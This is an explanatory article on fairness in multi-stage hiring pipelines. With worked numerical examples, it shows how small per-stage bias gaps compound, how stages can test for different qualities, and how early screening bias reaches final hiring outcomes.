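# Fairness in multi-stage decision pipelines: how bias at an early stage of hiring reaches the final decision

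## What is a decision pipeline, and when is one called fair?

A decision pipeline is a sequence of decisions in which only those who pass one stage reach the next. Hiring is the standard example. An employer cuts a large pool of applicants down to a shortlist, interviews the people on it, and makes an offer to one or a few of them. Computer scientists, economists and lawyers study the fairness of such sequences because an early decision determines who can be considered at every later stage. Most research on algorithmic fairness nevertheless looks at a single decision point. *We Need Fairness and Explainability in Algorithmic Hiring* (Schumann, Foster and colleagues, 2020) criticizes this approach as a poor fit for hiring, where many small decisions add up to one result.

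### One applicant's path

Suppose someone applies for a job at a large bank that screens applicants with game-based assessments from a vendor called pymetrics. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes this process using the vendor's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

The applicant makes the first decision by choosing to apply. The bank then directs the applicant to the vendor's platform to play 12 or 16 online games, which measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. A statistical model converts the gameplay into a score between 0 and 1. To build the model, the vendor uses gameplay from at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative examples. A score above 0.5 produces the label "recommend", and a score below 0.5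 produces "do not recommend". The model uses only the gameplay, not résumés or interviews.

Recruiters at the bank receive the recommendation and choose whom to interview. Some clients prefer recommendations in three colour bands or five tiers. On average, the models recommend 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Employers typically reject the rest. Since a position draws 2,404 applications on average, most likely nobody reads the rejected ones.

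Human-resources staff or other employees then interview the remaining candidates. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* that the interview questions can depend on earlier stages, for instance on answers to a screening questionnaire. The last stage is the offer. Employers sometimes run a background check first, and sometimes use software to estimate how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary. The manager who makes the offer knows a good deal about each finalist but usually nothing about the candidates the model rejected.

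Fabris and colleagues list games, recorded video interviews, questionnaires and chatbots as ways to screen applicants. They note that software that scores CVs against a job description can serve the same purpose.

### How common algorithmic screening is

Estimates of how many employers use algorithms or AI in hiring range from about 6% to over 90%, and much of the spread probably comes from differences in what each survey counts. The high figure, which Bommasani and colleagues take from earlier work, is the share of US employers that use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. These algorithms can include a simple rule that discards applications without a required licence, which few managers would call AI.

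Surveys that ask about AI give much lower numbers. SHRM, the US association for human-resources professionals, reported in *The State of AI in HR 2026* that 39% of organisations used AI somewhere in human resources in December 2025, and 27% used it in recruiting, which covers more than screening. SHRM's February 2025 survey, *2025 Talent Trends*, found that 43% of organisations used AI in human resources. It also gives figures of 51% for recruiting and 44% for screening résumés, which make sense only if each is a share of the group before it. On that reading, about one organisation in ten was screening résumés with AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Resource Management* (2025), a survey by the Austrian regulator RTR, found that 23% of firms with 50 or more staff used AI in recruitment in late 2024. A quarter of those, or about 6% of all the firms, used it to assess or pre-select applicants.

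Polls of hiring managers give higher figures. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a poll by the résumé company Resume Genius in which 79% of 1,000 US managers said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% named screening or ranking as a use. The Austrian figure deserves more weight because it comes from a representative sample, though it is now two years old.

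All of these surveys count employers, so they don't measure an applicant's chance of encountering an algorithm. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% told SHRM that they used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100, and large employers receive far more applications. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reports on a survey closer to the applicant's side, in which one application in 20 led to an interview and AI filters rejected the vast majority.

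### Kinds of pipeline

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, gave the idea a formal definition. Each stage applies a decision function to the applicant, and a rule says whether the result is good enough to go on. At the first unsatisfactory result the applicant fails and the process stops. Anyone who clears every rule receives the decision of the last stage. They distinguish three common forms:

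- In a filtering pipeline each stage says yes or no, and only those with a yes move on, as when an employer first picks interviewees and then picks hires from among them.
- In a cumulative pipeline a later stage can also use the earlier results. A parole board, for example, knows both the prisoner's risk score and the sentence.
- In an informed pipeline a later stage has summary statistics about the earlier ones, such as the racial or age make-up of everyone who applied.

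One process can take several of these forms at once. Hiring is always a filter, and it is also cumulative when the interviewer can look up the screening score. Bower and colleagues call the mortgage pipeline looping because a credit score helps decide who gets a loan, and past loan decisions feed back into the credit score.

### Type and signal

Economists who model hiring distinguish a candidate's type from the signals an employer sees. The type is the candidate's true value to the employer, which nobody observes directly. A signal is a noisy measurement of the type, such as an exam score, a grade, or an interview rating. A candidate whose type is 70 on some scale might get 64 on a test taken on a bad day and 75 from a friendly interviewer.

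A decision pipeline can be seen as a way to save resources when evaluating applicants. Schumann and colleagues describe a series of tiers, each taking more resources than the last and giving more reliable information. In their example of graduate admissions, a program checks minimum grades, then reads the application, holds a video call, and finally arranges a visit in person. Everyone goes through the first check, but only applicants still in the running reach the later stages, so the least reliable measurement often removes the most people.

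### Measures of fairness

We can compute all the usual measures on one invented pool of applicants. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply. Sixty from A and 40 from B are qualified, meaning their type is high enough for the job. The screen passes 50 people from A, 45 of them qualified, and 35 from B, 30 of them qualified.

The selection rate is the share of a group's candidates who pass. Here it is 50% for A and 35% for B.

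The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, which gives B a ratio of 35/50, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny, so this screen would attract it. Adverse impact, as Bommasani and colleagues apply the term, also requires that the gap be too large to put down to chance. They test this with

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ],

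where s is a group's selection rate, n its number of applicants and p the selection rate of the two groups together. The threshold is 1.96. In the example p is 85/200, or 0.425, and z comes to about 2.15, so the disparity counts. Had only 50 people applied from each group, with the same selection rates, z would be about 1.52 and it would not.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. The screen's rates differ by 15 percentage points, and would be equal if it passed 15 more people from B or 15 fewer from A.

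Equal opportunity requires equal chances for people who are equally qualified. The screen passes 45 of the 60 qualified applicants from A and 30 of the 40 from B. Both fractions are 75%, so the screen meets this standard, although it fails demographic parity and the four-fifths rule.

Which verdict to accept depends largely on how far one trusts the employer's judgement of who is "qualified". An employer can argue that the screen treats able people alike and that the ratio of 0.70 comes from the applicant pool. A critic can answer that nobody observes an applicant's type, and that the employer's idea of who is qualified comes from past ratings and past hires. Fabris and colleagues give the critic some support, reporting that measurement errors in hiring data are worse for some groups than for others, most seriously in the variables used to represent employability. If the employer had overlooked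 ten able people in group B, all of whom the screen rejected, the true pass rate for qualified applicants from B would be 30 out of 50, or 60%, and the screen would fail equal opportunity as well. Demographic parity is easy to check because it requires no judgement about who is qualified, but it ignores any real difference between the pools.

Individual fairness compares individuals rather than groups. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) defines it as similar outcomes for similar individuals. A probabilistic version requires that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. Suppose two of the 200 applicants have screening scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and the standard is that their chances of passing may differ by at most five times the difference in their scores, here 0.10. A cut-off at 0.5 gives the first applicant a chance of 1 and the second a chance of 0, a difference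 far above the limit. A lottery in which the chance of passing rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at a score of 0.6 gives them chances of 0.55 and 0.45, which just meets the standard. Any sharp cut-off violates this standard for applicants just above and below it. The factor of five is arbitrary, and the harder problem is that someone has to decide which differences between people matter.

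### One stage or the whole pipeline

These calculations concern the screen. Suppose a manager then interviews the 85 applicants who passed it and hires 17 of them, 10 from A and 7 from B.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the screen, out of all applicants | 50 of 100 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Getting the job, out of interviewees | 10 of 50 (20%) | 7 of 35 (20%) | 1.00 |
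| Getting the job, out of all applicants | 10 of 100 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 0.70 |

Per-stage fairness means that each stage meets a fairness condition when judged by itself. The manager meets demographic parity in this sense, having hired one in five interviewees from each group. End-to-end fairness means that the final outcome meets the condition when measured over everyone who applied. Measured that way, the process hires people from B at 0.70 times the rate for A. The two rows about getting the job describe the same 17 hires, but one divides them by the number of interviewees and the other by the number of applicants.

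The choice of denominator can change which group appears to be at a disadvantage. If the manager had hired 10 people from B instead of 7, each group would have had 10 hires from 100 applicants, which is end-to-end parity. But the hiring rates among interviewees would have been 20% for A and about 29% for B, so an auditor who looked only at the manager's stage would have found an impact ratio of 0.70 against group A.

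Both denominators are valid. The share of interviewees hired is the right measure of whether the manager treated them alike, but whether members of each group had the same chance of a job depends on the share of applicants hired. Reporting both avoids confusing them. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), which simulates hiring committees with language models in roles such as recruiter and manager, does this by recording a pass gap at the first stage and a separate conversion gap at the second. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, also treats fairness as dependent on the stage and recommends audits to find where a disparity enters.

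Even starting from "everyone who applied" is somewhat arbitrary. Fabris and colleagues begin their account of hiring with sourcing, the stage at which advertising and recommendation algorithms influence who hears of a vacancy. Selection rates calculated from applicants leave out people who never saw the advertisement. Pooling jobs can also mislead, because if one job favours group A and another favours group B, the combined impact ratio can be near 1. Partly for this reason, Bommasani and colleagues compute impact ratios for each position separately.

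In practice, few of the people involved could fill in all three rows of the table. The pymetrics records end at the recommendation, before interviews and hiring, so the vendor can calculate the first row at most. Even that requires knowing who belongs to which group, and only 40.2% of applicants in the data had reported their race. A manager meets only the people on the shortlist. Bower and colleagues observe that the parties running different stages may also have different goals, as when a recruiter judges the quality of a résumé and the manager judges fitness for the job.

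This division of labour makes per-stage fairness attractive, since each party could look after only its own decision. Bower and colleagues hoped to find conditions under which fair stages would make a fair pipeline, and showed that in general they need not. They also asked whether a later decision can correct unfairness at an earlier one, and how much of the fairness achieved early on remains at the end. For hiring, the questions are whether the employer who makes the final choice will undo a bias in the screen, pass it on or add to it, and at which stage a fairness requirement would do the most good.

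## How can every stage be fair and the whole pipeline unfair?

A pipeline can be unfair even when every stage passes a fairness test, and this can happen in three ways. Each stage may have a gap between groups that is small enough to pass the test, but the gaps compound across stages. The stages may select for different qualities, so that someone who could do the job well fails a screen for something else. Or a stage may compare candidates only with the others who remain, so that two similar people may face very different competition.

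### Small gaps multiply

Because a candidate has to pass every stage, a group's selection rate for the whole pipeline is the product of its pass rates at the separate stages, where each rate counts only the people who reached that stage. Dividing group B's product by group A's gives the same rule for impact ratios. With k stages,

r = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k,

where r is the end-to-end impact ratio and r₁ to r_k are the ratios at the stages.

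Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and each of three stages has an impact ratio of 0.85.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |
| Pass the screen | 400 (40%) | 340 (34%) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Pass the interview | 100 (25%) | about 72 (21.25%) | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Get an offer | 25 (25%) | about 15 (21.25%) | 0.85 | 0.61 |

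All three stages satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the whole pipeline fails it, with a ratio of 0.61. Because the stage ratios multiply, a pipeline with a ratio of at least 0.8 at each stage can have an overall ratio as low as 0.64 after two stages, 0.51 after three and 0.33 after five. To guarantee an overall ratio of 0.8 across k stages, each stage needs a ratio of at least 0.8^(1/k), which is about 0.89 for two stages, 0.93 for three and 0.96 for five.

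Ratios in this range occur in practice. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found that the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants across all positions combined, a ratio of 0.90. Two later stages with the same ratio would bring the overall ratio down to 0.73, though the data do not cover those stages.

Late gaps are even harder to detect with tests of statistical significance, because fewer people remain. In the example, the z statistic is about 2.8 for the screen, 1.2 for the interview and 0.6 for the offer. For the whole pipeline it is about 1.5, below the threshold of 1.96. With 2,000 applicants from each group, z for the whole pipeline would be about 2.2, and the pipeline would show adverse impact on both the practical and the statistical test. No single stage would show it on both. The screen's gap would be statistically significant, but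 its ratio is above 0.8, and the gaps at interview and offer would still not be significant.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of the public employment agency Barcelona Activa, describes how such gaps build up. A candidate who is slightly less likely to appear in a platform's search results is also less likely to get a human review, and much less likely to reach a shortlist. The agency shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates and 5.80% of candidates from other EU countries, a ratio of 0.565. It forwarded 0.518% of Spanish candidates and 0.200% of the other EU candidates to employers, a ratio of 0.386. If both pairs of rates have the same denominator, the ratio for the forwarding stage alone was about 0.68, and multiplying it by 0.565 gives the overall ratio. Galdón-Clavell treats these figures as indicative only, because 14.5% of the records lack a country of origin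 and the data contain nothing on language skills or the recognition of foreign qualifications. Both gaps are also too large to pass the four-fifths rule, so the example shows how gaps multiply across stages but not how they can go undetected at each one.

Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a balanced overall result can hide unequal stages or unequal treatment in some kinds of job. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted women at 0.758 times the rate for men.

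The same arithmetic applies to equal opportunity if we count only qualified people. *Multi Stage Screening* (Blum, Stangl and Vakilian, 2022) models hiring as a series of cheap tests before an expensive final interview. A qualified person's chance of reaching the interview is the product of the chances of passing each test, and equal opportunity requires this product to be the same for every group. If qualified people from B pass each of three tests slightly less often than qualified people from A, the disadvantage grows as it does in the table.

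### Stages can test for different things

Requiring exactly equal rates would prevent small gaps from building up, but for equal opportunity this works only if "qualified" means the same thing at every stage. Bower and colleagues derived a result that shows this requirement.

Let Q mean that a person is qualified for the job, S that the person passes the screen, and H that the employer hires them. P_A and P_B are probabilities within each group. Bower and colleagues add a multiplier to equal opportunity, so that a stage can favour a group to make up for a known bias. They make three assumptions:

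1. The screen passes qualified people from B at no less than (1 + ε) times the rate for A: P_B(S | Q) ≥ (1 + ε) P_A(S | Q).
2. Among qualified people who passed the screen, the employer hires those from B at no less than (1 + δ) times the rate for A: P_B(H | S, Q) ≥ (1 + δ) P_A(H | S, Q).
3. Nobody gets the job without passing the screen.

Because of the third assumption, a qualified person's chance of the job is the chance of passing the screen times the chance of an offer after passing it. So

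P_B(H | Q) = P_B(S | Q) × P_B(H | S, Q)

≥ (1 + ε) P_A(S | Q) × (1 + δ) P_A(H | S, Q)

= (1 + ε)(1 + δ) P_A(H | Q).

If both multipliers are 1 and the inequalities are equalities, the whole pipeline satisfies equal opportunity.

Bower and colleagues illustrate the formula with a company that has 90 applicants from a majority and 10 from a minority, equally qualified on average. It interviews 20 people and hires 2. With no preference at either stage, it hires an average of 1.8 people from the majority and 0.2 from the minority. If the company makes minority applicants three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview, it interviews 15 people from the majority and 5 from the minority, and hires 1.5 and 0.5 on average. If it applies the same preference at the hiring stage instead, it interviews 18 and 2 but still hires 1.5 and 0.5 on average. Under these assumptions, the expected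 result is the same whichever stage the preference applies to. But if the screen lets through only one or two people from the minority, the employer cannot hire more than that, however strong the preference at the end.

The first assumption, that the screen is fair to people who are qualified for the job, is the weak point, because a screen may look only at the CV. Bower and colleagues give the example of someone who has the skills for the job but never received guidance on writing a good CV. A screener who wants to be fair may treat equally good CVs equally, which is different from being fair to qualified people.

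Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 people who are qualified for the job. Ninety of those in A have a polished CV, compared with 60 in B. The screen passes 80% of people with polished CVs and nobody else, and the manager hires half of the qualified people who reach the interview.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified for the job | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, with a polished CV | 90 | 60 |
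| Passing the screen | 72 | 48 |
| Hired | 36 | 24 |

The screen passes 80% of polished CVs from each group, and the manager hires half of the qualified interviewees from each group. Each stage therefore meets equal opportunity by its own criterion. Yet a qualified person has a 36% chance of being hired in group A and a 24% chance in group B. Setting a stricter limit on the gap at each stage would not help, because both gaps are already zero.

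Bower and colleagues attribute the problem to the ratio of the pass rate for people with the quality the screen selects for to the pass rate for people qualified for the job. The ratio here is 0.80/0.72, or 1.11, for group A and 0.80/0.48, or 1.67, for group B. They would like the two rates to be as close as possible, but an equal ratio in both groups is enough for equality between them. If 75 qualified people in each group had polished CVs, the screen would still reject many good candidates, but 30 people from each group would get the job.

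Correcting the pipeline's unfairness at the screening stage would make the screen unfair by its own standard. To let through 48 qualified people from each group, it would have to pass 80% of the polished CVs from B and only 53% of those from A. The screener would also find no reason to do this in its own records, where rejecting a qualified person with a poor CV looks correct. The mismatch is most likely to persist when an outside vendor runs the screen and never learns how well the people it rejected would have done.

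A related problem arises when every stage tests for the right quality but measures it less accurately in one group. Suppose an employer gives everyone the same two tests, each with a pass mark of 60. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 points in group A and 20 in group B. A candidate whose true level is 70 has an 84% chance of passing each test in A and a 69% chance in B, so the chances of passing both are 71% and 48%. For a candidate whose true level is 50, the chances of passing both are 2.5% in A and 9.5% in B. Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019), in *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*, prove that when noise levels differ between groups, an employer cannot give everyone the same number of tests, apply the same decision rule and get the same outcomes in both groups.

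Recent theoretical work has found similar mismatches when the goal is group balance. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), which analyzes employers who inspect candidates one after another, shows that parity in who gets inspected and parity in who gets selected require different policies. The best policy under parity in selection keeps the order of candidates within each group, while the best policy under parity in inspection may change it. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows that a gender-balanced shortlist can lead to unbalanced hiring even if the manager has no gender bias, depending on how closely the manager's criteria match the screen's.

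### The comparison group changes

So far each person's result has depended only on that person. In most hiring it also depends on who else is there. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, began the general study of systems whose components are each fair in isolation, and identified several ways in which such systems go wrong. They work mainly with individual fairness. If D(u, v) is the difference between two people for the purpose at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p_u is person u's chance of a yes, the condition is

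|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

for every pair of people, so that two equally suitable people must have equal chances.

Dwork and Ilvento's leading example is about online advertising, and it applies to the sourcing stage of hiring. An employer and a seller of household goods compete to show advertisements to the same users. Suppose the employer bids with probability 0.8 for each of two equally qualified people. The seller bids with probability 0.6 for the first person, who is a better prospect for household goods, and 0.2 for the second. When both advertisers bid, the seller always wins. The first person therefore sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even though each advertiser bid fairly for its own purpose. Dwork and Ilvento prove that fair bidding can fail in this way for any two tasks that distinguish between people, whatever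 rule decides who wins when both bid.

Group measures can miss this kind of exclusion. If the seller bids highest for new mothers, the employer may notice that too few women see its advertisement and raise its bids for all women. It then reaches more women who are not mothers, and the overall figures for men and women become equal. New mothers still don't see the advertisement, and the employer may not be allowed to collect the data that would reveal this.

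#### Testing on the wrong population

Another example from Dwork and Ilvento shows why it matters which people a test is checked on. Everyone in group B has a medium level of qualification and a 75% chance of passing. Half of group A has a high level and always passes, while the other half has a low level and passes half the time. The average pass rate is 75% in both groups. If applicants get two attempts and need to pass only once, the rates become unequal, at 93.75% in B and 87.5% in A.

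In a pipeline, a candidate must pass both tests, which reverses the difference between the groups. In group A, 62.5% pass both, compared with 56.25% in group B. A vendor that checks each test separately on all applicants would find equal pass rates both times. But two-thirds of the people from A who pass the first test are people who always pass, so 83% of A's remaining candidates pass the second test, compared with 75% of B's. The vendor would find this gap by checking the second test only on the people who take it.

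#### Fair shortlists and fair comparisons

*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies pipelines in which a later stage considers the surviving group as a whole. When every stage judges each person separately, and two people's chances of passing differ by at most D at each of k stages, their chances of passing all the stages differ by at most k × D. For example, pass rates of 90% and 85% at each of three stages give overall pass rates of 73% and 61%, a difference of 12 percentage points, which is within the limit of 15. Dwork and colleagues show that no such limit exists when the later stage responds to the composition of the group, even with two stages.

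The selection stage in their model chooses a cohort, such as a shortlist or a project team. Under Dwork and Ilvento's earlier definition, a fair selector must choose exactly n people, and any two people's chances of being chosen may differ by at most D(u, v). This is harder than judging people fairly one at a time. An employer who interviews in order of application and stops when the places are full may judge everyone it sees fairly, but it can still favour friends of current employees, who tend to hear of the vacancy first. One solution, called PermuteThenClassify, puts all applicants in random order and applies a fair decision to each until n have passed, filling any remaining places from the end of the list. *Fair and Optimal Cohort Selection for Linear Utilities* (2021) extends the problem to choosing the most useful cohort that still satisfies the fairness condition.

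The later stage gives each member of the cohort a score, which can represent a bonus or a chance of promotion. Dwork and colleagues call this stage fair within the cohort if the scores of any two members u and v differ by at most D(u, v). This condition does not limit how much the same person's score could differ between two cohorts.

That omission is enough to make the pipeline arbitrarily unfair. Suppose 40 equally qualified people apply, and the employer divides them into four fixed lists of ten and picks one list at random to interview. If it picks the third list, the manager makes everyone on it an offer. Otherwise nobody gets one. Every applicant has a one-in-four chance of an interview, so the selection is fair. The manager treats everyone on the chosen list alike, so the second stage is fair within the cohort. But people on the third list get an offer whenever they get an interview,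 and the other 30 applicants never get an offer. Since all 40 are equally qualified, D is zero for every pair of them, so no multiple of D allows any difference in their chances. The same thing could happen if the third list contained only members of one group.

In a more realistic version, a company forms teams fairly and later promotes the best performer on each team. Dwork and colleagues calculate the chances of promotion on two teams under a rule that favours the most qualified members as far as fairness within the team allows. They also calculate bonuses under a different policy, which pays every member the same amount based on the team's average.

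| Team | Member | Qualification | Chance of promotion | Equal bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.8 | 35% | 60 |
| 1 | Eve | 0.8 | 35% | 60 |
| 1 | Bob | 0.7 | 25% | 60 |
| 1 | Charlie | 0.5 | 5% | 60 |
| 1 | Dan | 0.2 | 0% | 60 |
| 2 | Frank | 0.8 | 57% | 40 |
| 2 | George | 0.6 | 36% | 40 |
| 2 | Julia | 0.3 | 7% | 40 |
| 2 | Ivan | 0.2 | 0% | 40 |
| 2 | Harriet | 0.1 | 0% | 40 |

Within each team, any two people's chances of promotion differ by no more than their qualifications do, apart from rounding. Between the teams, the differences are much larger. Frank and Alice are equally qualified, but Frank's chance is 22 percentage points higher. George is much less qualified than Alice but has a slightly better chance. With the equal bonus, Frank instead gets less than Alice.

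A company can produce such differences with good intentions. Suppose it struggles to keep minority staff, so it places its most talented minority hires together for mutual support and spreads the talented majority hires one to a team. The minority hires then compete with each other and win fewer promotions. If the company separates them so that each can stand out, they do better under the promotion rule but worse under the equal bonus, because their teams are weaker on average. A manager who wanted to hold the minority back could use the same methods and give the same explanations.

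#### Which chances to compare

Even people who know the whole pipeline may disagree about what to compare. The unconditional distribution covers everyone who applied and gives a score of zero to those not selected. The conditional distribution covers each person's results only when that person is selected.

Suppose two candidates differ by D = 0.05 and each has a 10% chance of a job offer, but they never appear in the same cohort. Unconditional fairness requires 0.1 × |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ 0.05, where f is the chance of promotion after hiring, so their chances of promotion may differ by up to 50 percentage points. One candidate could be offered a job with a 70% chance of promotion and the other a job with a 20% chance. Conditional fairness would limit the difference to 5 points. Dwork and colleagues consider the conditional view especially important for bonuses and promotions long after hiring.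 They think the unconditional view may suit stages that follow each other quickly, such as résumé screening and interviews, where only the final result matters to the applicant.

Averages can also hide a difference in certainty. Suppose two equally qualified people have the same chance of an offer. Any offer the first person receives comes with a 70% chance of promotion. Any offer the second person receives has a 70% chance of being one that guarantees promotion, and otherwise it rules promotion out. Their average chances of promotion are equal, but only the second person knows on joining whether a promotion will follow.

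Dwork and colleagues capture this with a measure called mass-moving distance. It is the smallest number v for which shifting each score by at most v/2 can make the two distributions agree on all but at most v/2 of the probability. For the two people just described, it is 0.6, although their average scores are the same. If one person always scored 0.70 and the other scored 0.69 or 0.71 with equal probability, it would be at most 0.02. The measure is therefore small when the scores differ only trivially, but larger when there is a real difference in certainty.

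#### Why checking each stage misses the problem

An auditor of the selection stage would compare Alice's and Frank's chances of joining a team and could find them equal. An auditor of promotions would compare the members of each team and also find nothing wrong. The unfairness comes from how team assignments combine with the manager's scoring, which neither audit checks. Comparing the teams' average quality isn't enough either, because a company can put each minority member on a team with a slightly stronger majority colleague, so that minority members seldom come first even if the teams have similar averages.

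Comparing the final outcomes of everyone who applied would reveal the unfairness in the example of the four lists, but Dwork and colleagues see three drawbacks to relying on this check. It gives little guidance on how to design either stage, it can miss problems with conditional chances and certainty, and it ties the employer to one fixed combination of stages. The check is also hard to carry out in practice, because individual fairness concerns chances, and an employer's records usually contain only the shortlist it drew up for a vacancy, not the others it might have drawn up.

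#### Selection that stays fair later on

Dwork and colleagues propose designing the selection stage to work with many possible later stages. They call a selection mechanism robust to a family of scoring rules if, for every rule in the family, the final outcomes of any two people u and v differ by at most a fixed multiple of D(u, v). The employer can then change its bonus or promotion policy without redesigning the selection stage, as long as the new policy belongs to the family.

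This requires the people responsible for the later stage to describe in advance how much their rules may depend on the cohort. For any two pairs of a person and a cohort, they give the largest difference in score that a permitted rule could produce. They may overestimate this difference, but doing so makes the selector's task harder. The selector then groups the pairs that the rules treat alike and ensures that similar people have similar chances of ending up in each group. Dwork and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient for robustness and, for some broad families of rules, also necessary.

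They give mechanisms for two kinds of policy:

- Under an interchangeability policy, replacing one person on a shortlist with a similar person gives the newcomer a similar score. PermuteThenClassify is robust to such policies on the unconditional view. For the conditional view, Dwork and colleagues devised a different mechanism. It gives each applicant a weight, with similar weights for similar people, and tosses a coin for each applicant that comes up heads with a probability equal to the weight. If at least as many people get heads as there are places, it picks the required number at random from among them. Otherwise it starts again.
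- Under a quality-based policy, scores depend only on how many people of each quality level the cohort contains. The selector first decides how many to take from each level and then chooses fairly within the levels. This suits an employer who needs a particular mix of experienced and inexperienced people. The shares taken from two levels may differ only as far as the difference in quality between them justifies.

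With 40 equally qualified applicants, the coin-tossing mechanism makes every possible shortlist of ten equally likely, so it could never choose only among the four fixed lists. The guarantee still depends on the manager, because a rule that rewards one particular list and ignores all similar ones would violate the interchangeability policy and fall outside the family.

The requirements are demanding. Someone has to supply the measure of similarity D, and Dwork and colleagues assume that both stages use the same one. The guarantee therefore does not solve the problem of the polished CVs, where the stages disagree about who is qualified. The later stage must also keep to its declared policy, so a company may not switch to equal bonuses because it dislikes the person who would have received the largest one. Some families of scoring rules allow no robust selection. Robustness is easiest to achieve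 when a manager scores each person against a fixed standard and ignores the rest of the cohort, because any individually fair selection is then robust. An employer with a single vacancy and several good finalists can't do this, since it has to compare them.

### When fair stages do make a fair pipeline

*The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) proves that group fairness at every stage implies group fairness at the end, for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. A group's final selection rate is the product of its pass rates at each stage, so groups with equal pass rates at every stage have equal final rates. The paper also shows that one can check the stages either by comparing pass rates among the people who reached each stage or by comparing the shares of all original applicants who remain after it. A group's pass rate at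 a stage is the share remaining after it divided by the share remaining before it, so if both shares are equal across groups, the pass rates are too.

The result holds under conditions that exclude the failures described above:

- The rates are exactly equal. If the stages have a tolerance, it must be small enough that the product of the gaps stays within the limit for the whole pipeline.
- The rates at each stage refer to the people who reached it, or to everyone who applied and is still in the running. Checking each test separately on all applicants is not enough.
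- For equal opportunity, every stage uses the same definition of a qualified person. Demographic parity doesn't need this condition.

The guarantee covers only the groups compared. Equal rates for men and women at every stage do not guarantee equal rates for mothers. They also do not guarantee individual fairness, which requires either a later stage that ignores the cohort's composition or a selection mechanism that is robust to it.

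The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend from one hiring round to several. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) shows that a system can keep demographic parity within a tolerance in each of two periods and violate it almost completely over both. Suppose that 10 people from A and 990 from B apply in one round, and the employer accepts one from each group. In the next round, 990 from A and 10 from B apply, and it accepts all but one from each. The selection rates differ by just under 10 percentage points in each round, but over both rounds the employer accepts 990 of 1,000 applicants from A and 10 of 1,000 from B. Exact parity in each round would not prevent such a gap. If the acceptance rate were 10% for everyone in the first round and 90% for everyone in the second, the overall rates would still be about 89% for A and 11% for B, because most people from A applied in the second round and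 most from B in the first.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a survey, concludes from the work on composition that an analysis of bias has to cover the whole system, including the people and procedures around the algorithms. Such an analysis is also needed because a pipeline can be fair even when its individual stages are not. Blum and colleagues describe two tests, each of which works well for only one of two groups, A and B. The first passes three-quarters of the qualified people in A and none of the unqualified, but passes half of everyone in B. The second does the same with the groups swapped. An employer can apply only the first test to A and only the second to B. Three-quarters of the qualified people in each group then reach the final interview, and no unqualified person does, although each stage rejects people from only one group. If a regulator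 required every stage to pass qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and unqualified people likewise, the employer could comply only by ignoring both tests.

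## How does bias at an early stage reach the later ones?

A biased screen can influence later decisions even when nobody at the later stages is biased. The screen removes some candidates, and for those it passes, a biased score may stay in the file that the manager reads. The screen also determines whose work the employer observes, which affects the data for the next model and the employer's beliefs about future applicants. People at a later stage can correct some of this damage if they know about the bias, but they cannot hire candidates the screen removed.

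### Candidates who never arrive

Suppose the types in groups A and B follow the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The screen gives each applicant a score equal to type plus independent noise, also with variance 1, and passes everyone who scores above 1. But it lowers every group B applicant's score by 0.5, perhaps because the model penalizes a college that many people in the group attended. An applicant from B therefore needs an undistorted score above 1.5 to pass.

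| | Group A | Group B, marked down by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who pass the screen | 24% | 14% |
| Average type of those who pass | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| Chance of passing for someone of type 1.5 | 69% | 50% |

The screen's impact ratio is 0.60. If the employer then interviews everyone who passes, learns each person's type exactly and hires anyone above 1, it hires 10.8% of all applicants from A and 8.0% from B, and the ratio rises to 0.74. It rises because the interview removes weak candidates in A who passed the screen with lucky scores. People of type 1.5 get the job whenever they pass the screen, so their chances are still 69% in A and 50% in B. Any later stage that treats such people alike multiplies both chances by the same number and leaves their ratio at 0.72.

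A manager who gives preference to B can narrow this gap but can choose only among the people who passed the screen, as in Bower and colleagues' example of minority interviewees. If the manager hires 80% of the type-1.5 candidates who pass from A, then 55% of all type-1.5 applicants from A get a job. Only 50% of type-1.5 applicants from B pass the screen, so even hiring all of them would not match A's rate.

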